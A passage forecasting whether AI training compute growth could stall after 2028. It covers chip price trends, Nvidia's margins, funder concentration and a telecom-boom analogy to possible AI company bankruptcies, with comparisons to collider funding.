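It would be almost as serious if chip prices stopped falling, because computing power would then stop growing soon after budgets did. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expects some relief because Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink, lowering prices for a while. Nesov calculates that removing the margins entirely would cut a system's cost by at most about 60 per cent, which ordinary progress would achieve in less than three years.

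The number of funders could also fall. If losses drove out all but one or two companies, or if governments took over the largest projects, a single refusal could stop growth at the frontier, as the 1993 vote in Congress did. If the next real improvement in AI came only after a large and uncertain jump in compute, companies would face the problem physicists have had since the discovery of the Higgs boson. Funders might be slow to notice that progress had slowed. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* thinks that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because researchers take time to make full use of the machines they have.

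In his discussion on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov imagines bankruptcies among AI companies in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, rather than a smooth levelling off. He bases this on the telecommunications boom of around 2000, whose largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money. The biggest technology companies took about 25 years to be able to spend three or four times as much in a year. He calculates that if AI followed the same course, training compute would still grow another 2,000-fold by about 2045, mostly because chips would keep getting cheaper. Collider builders have had no comparable fall in prices to offset flat budgets.
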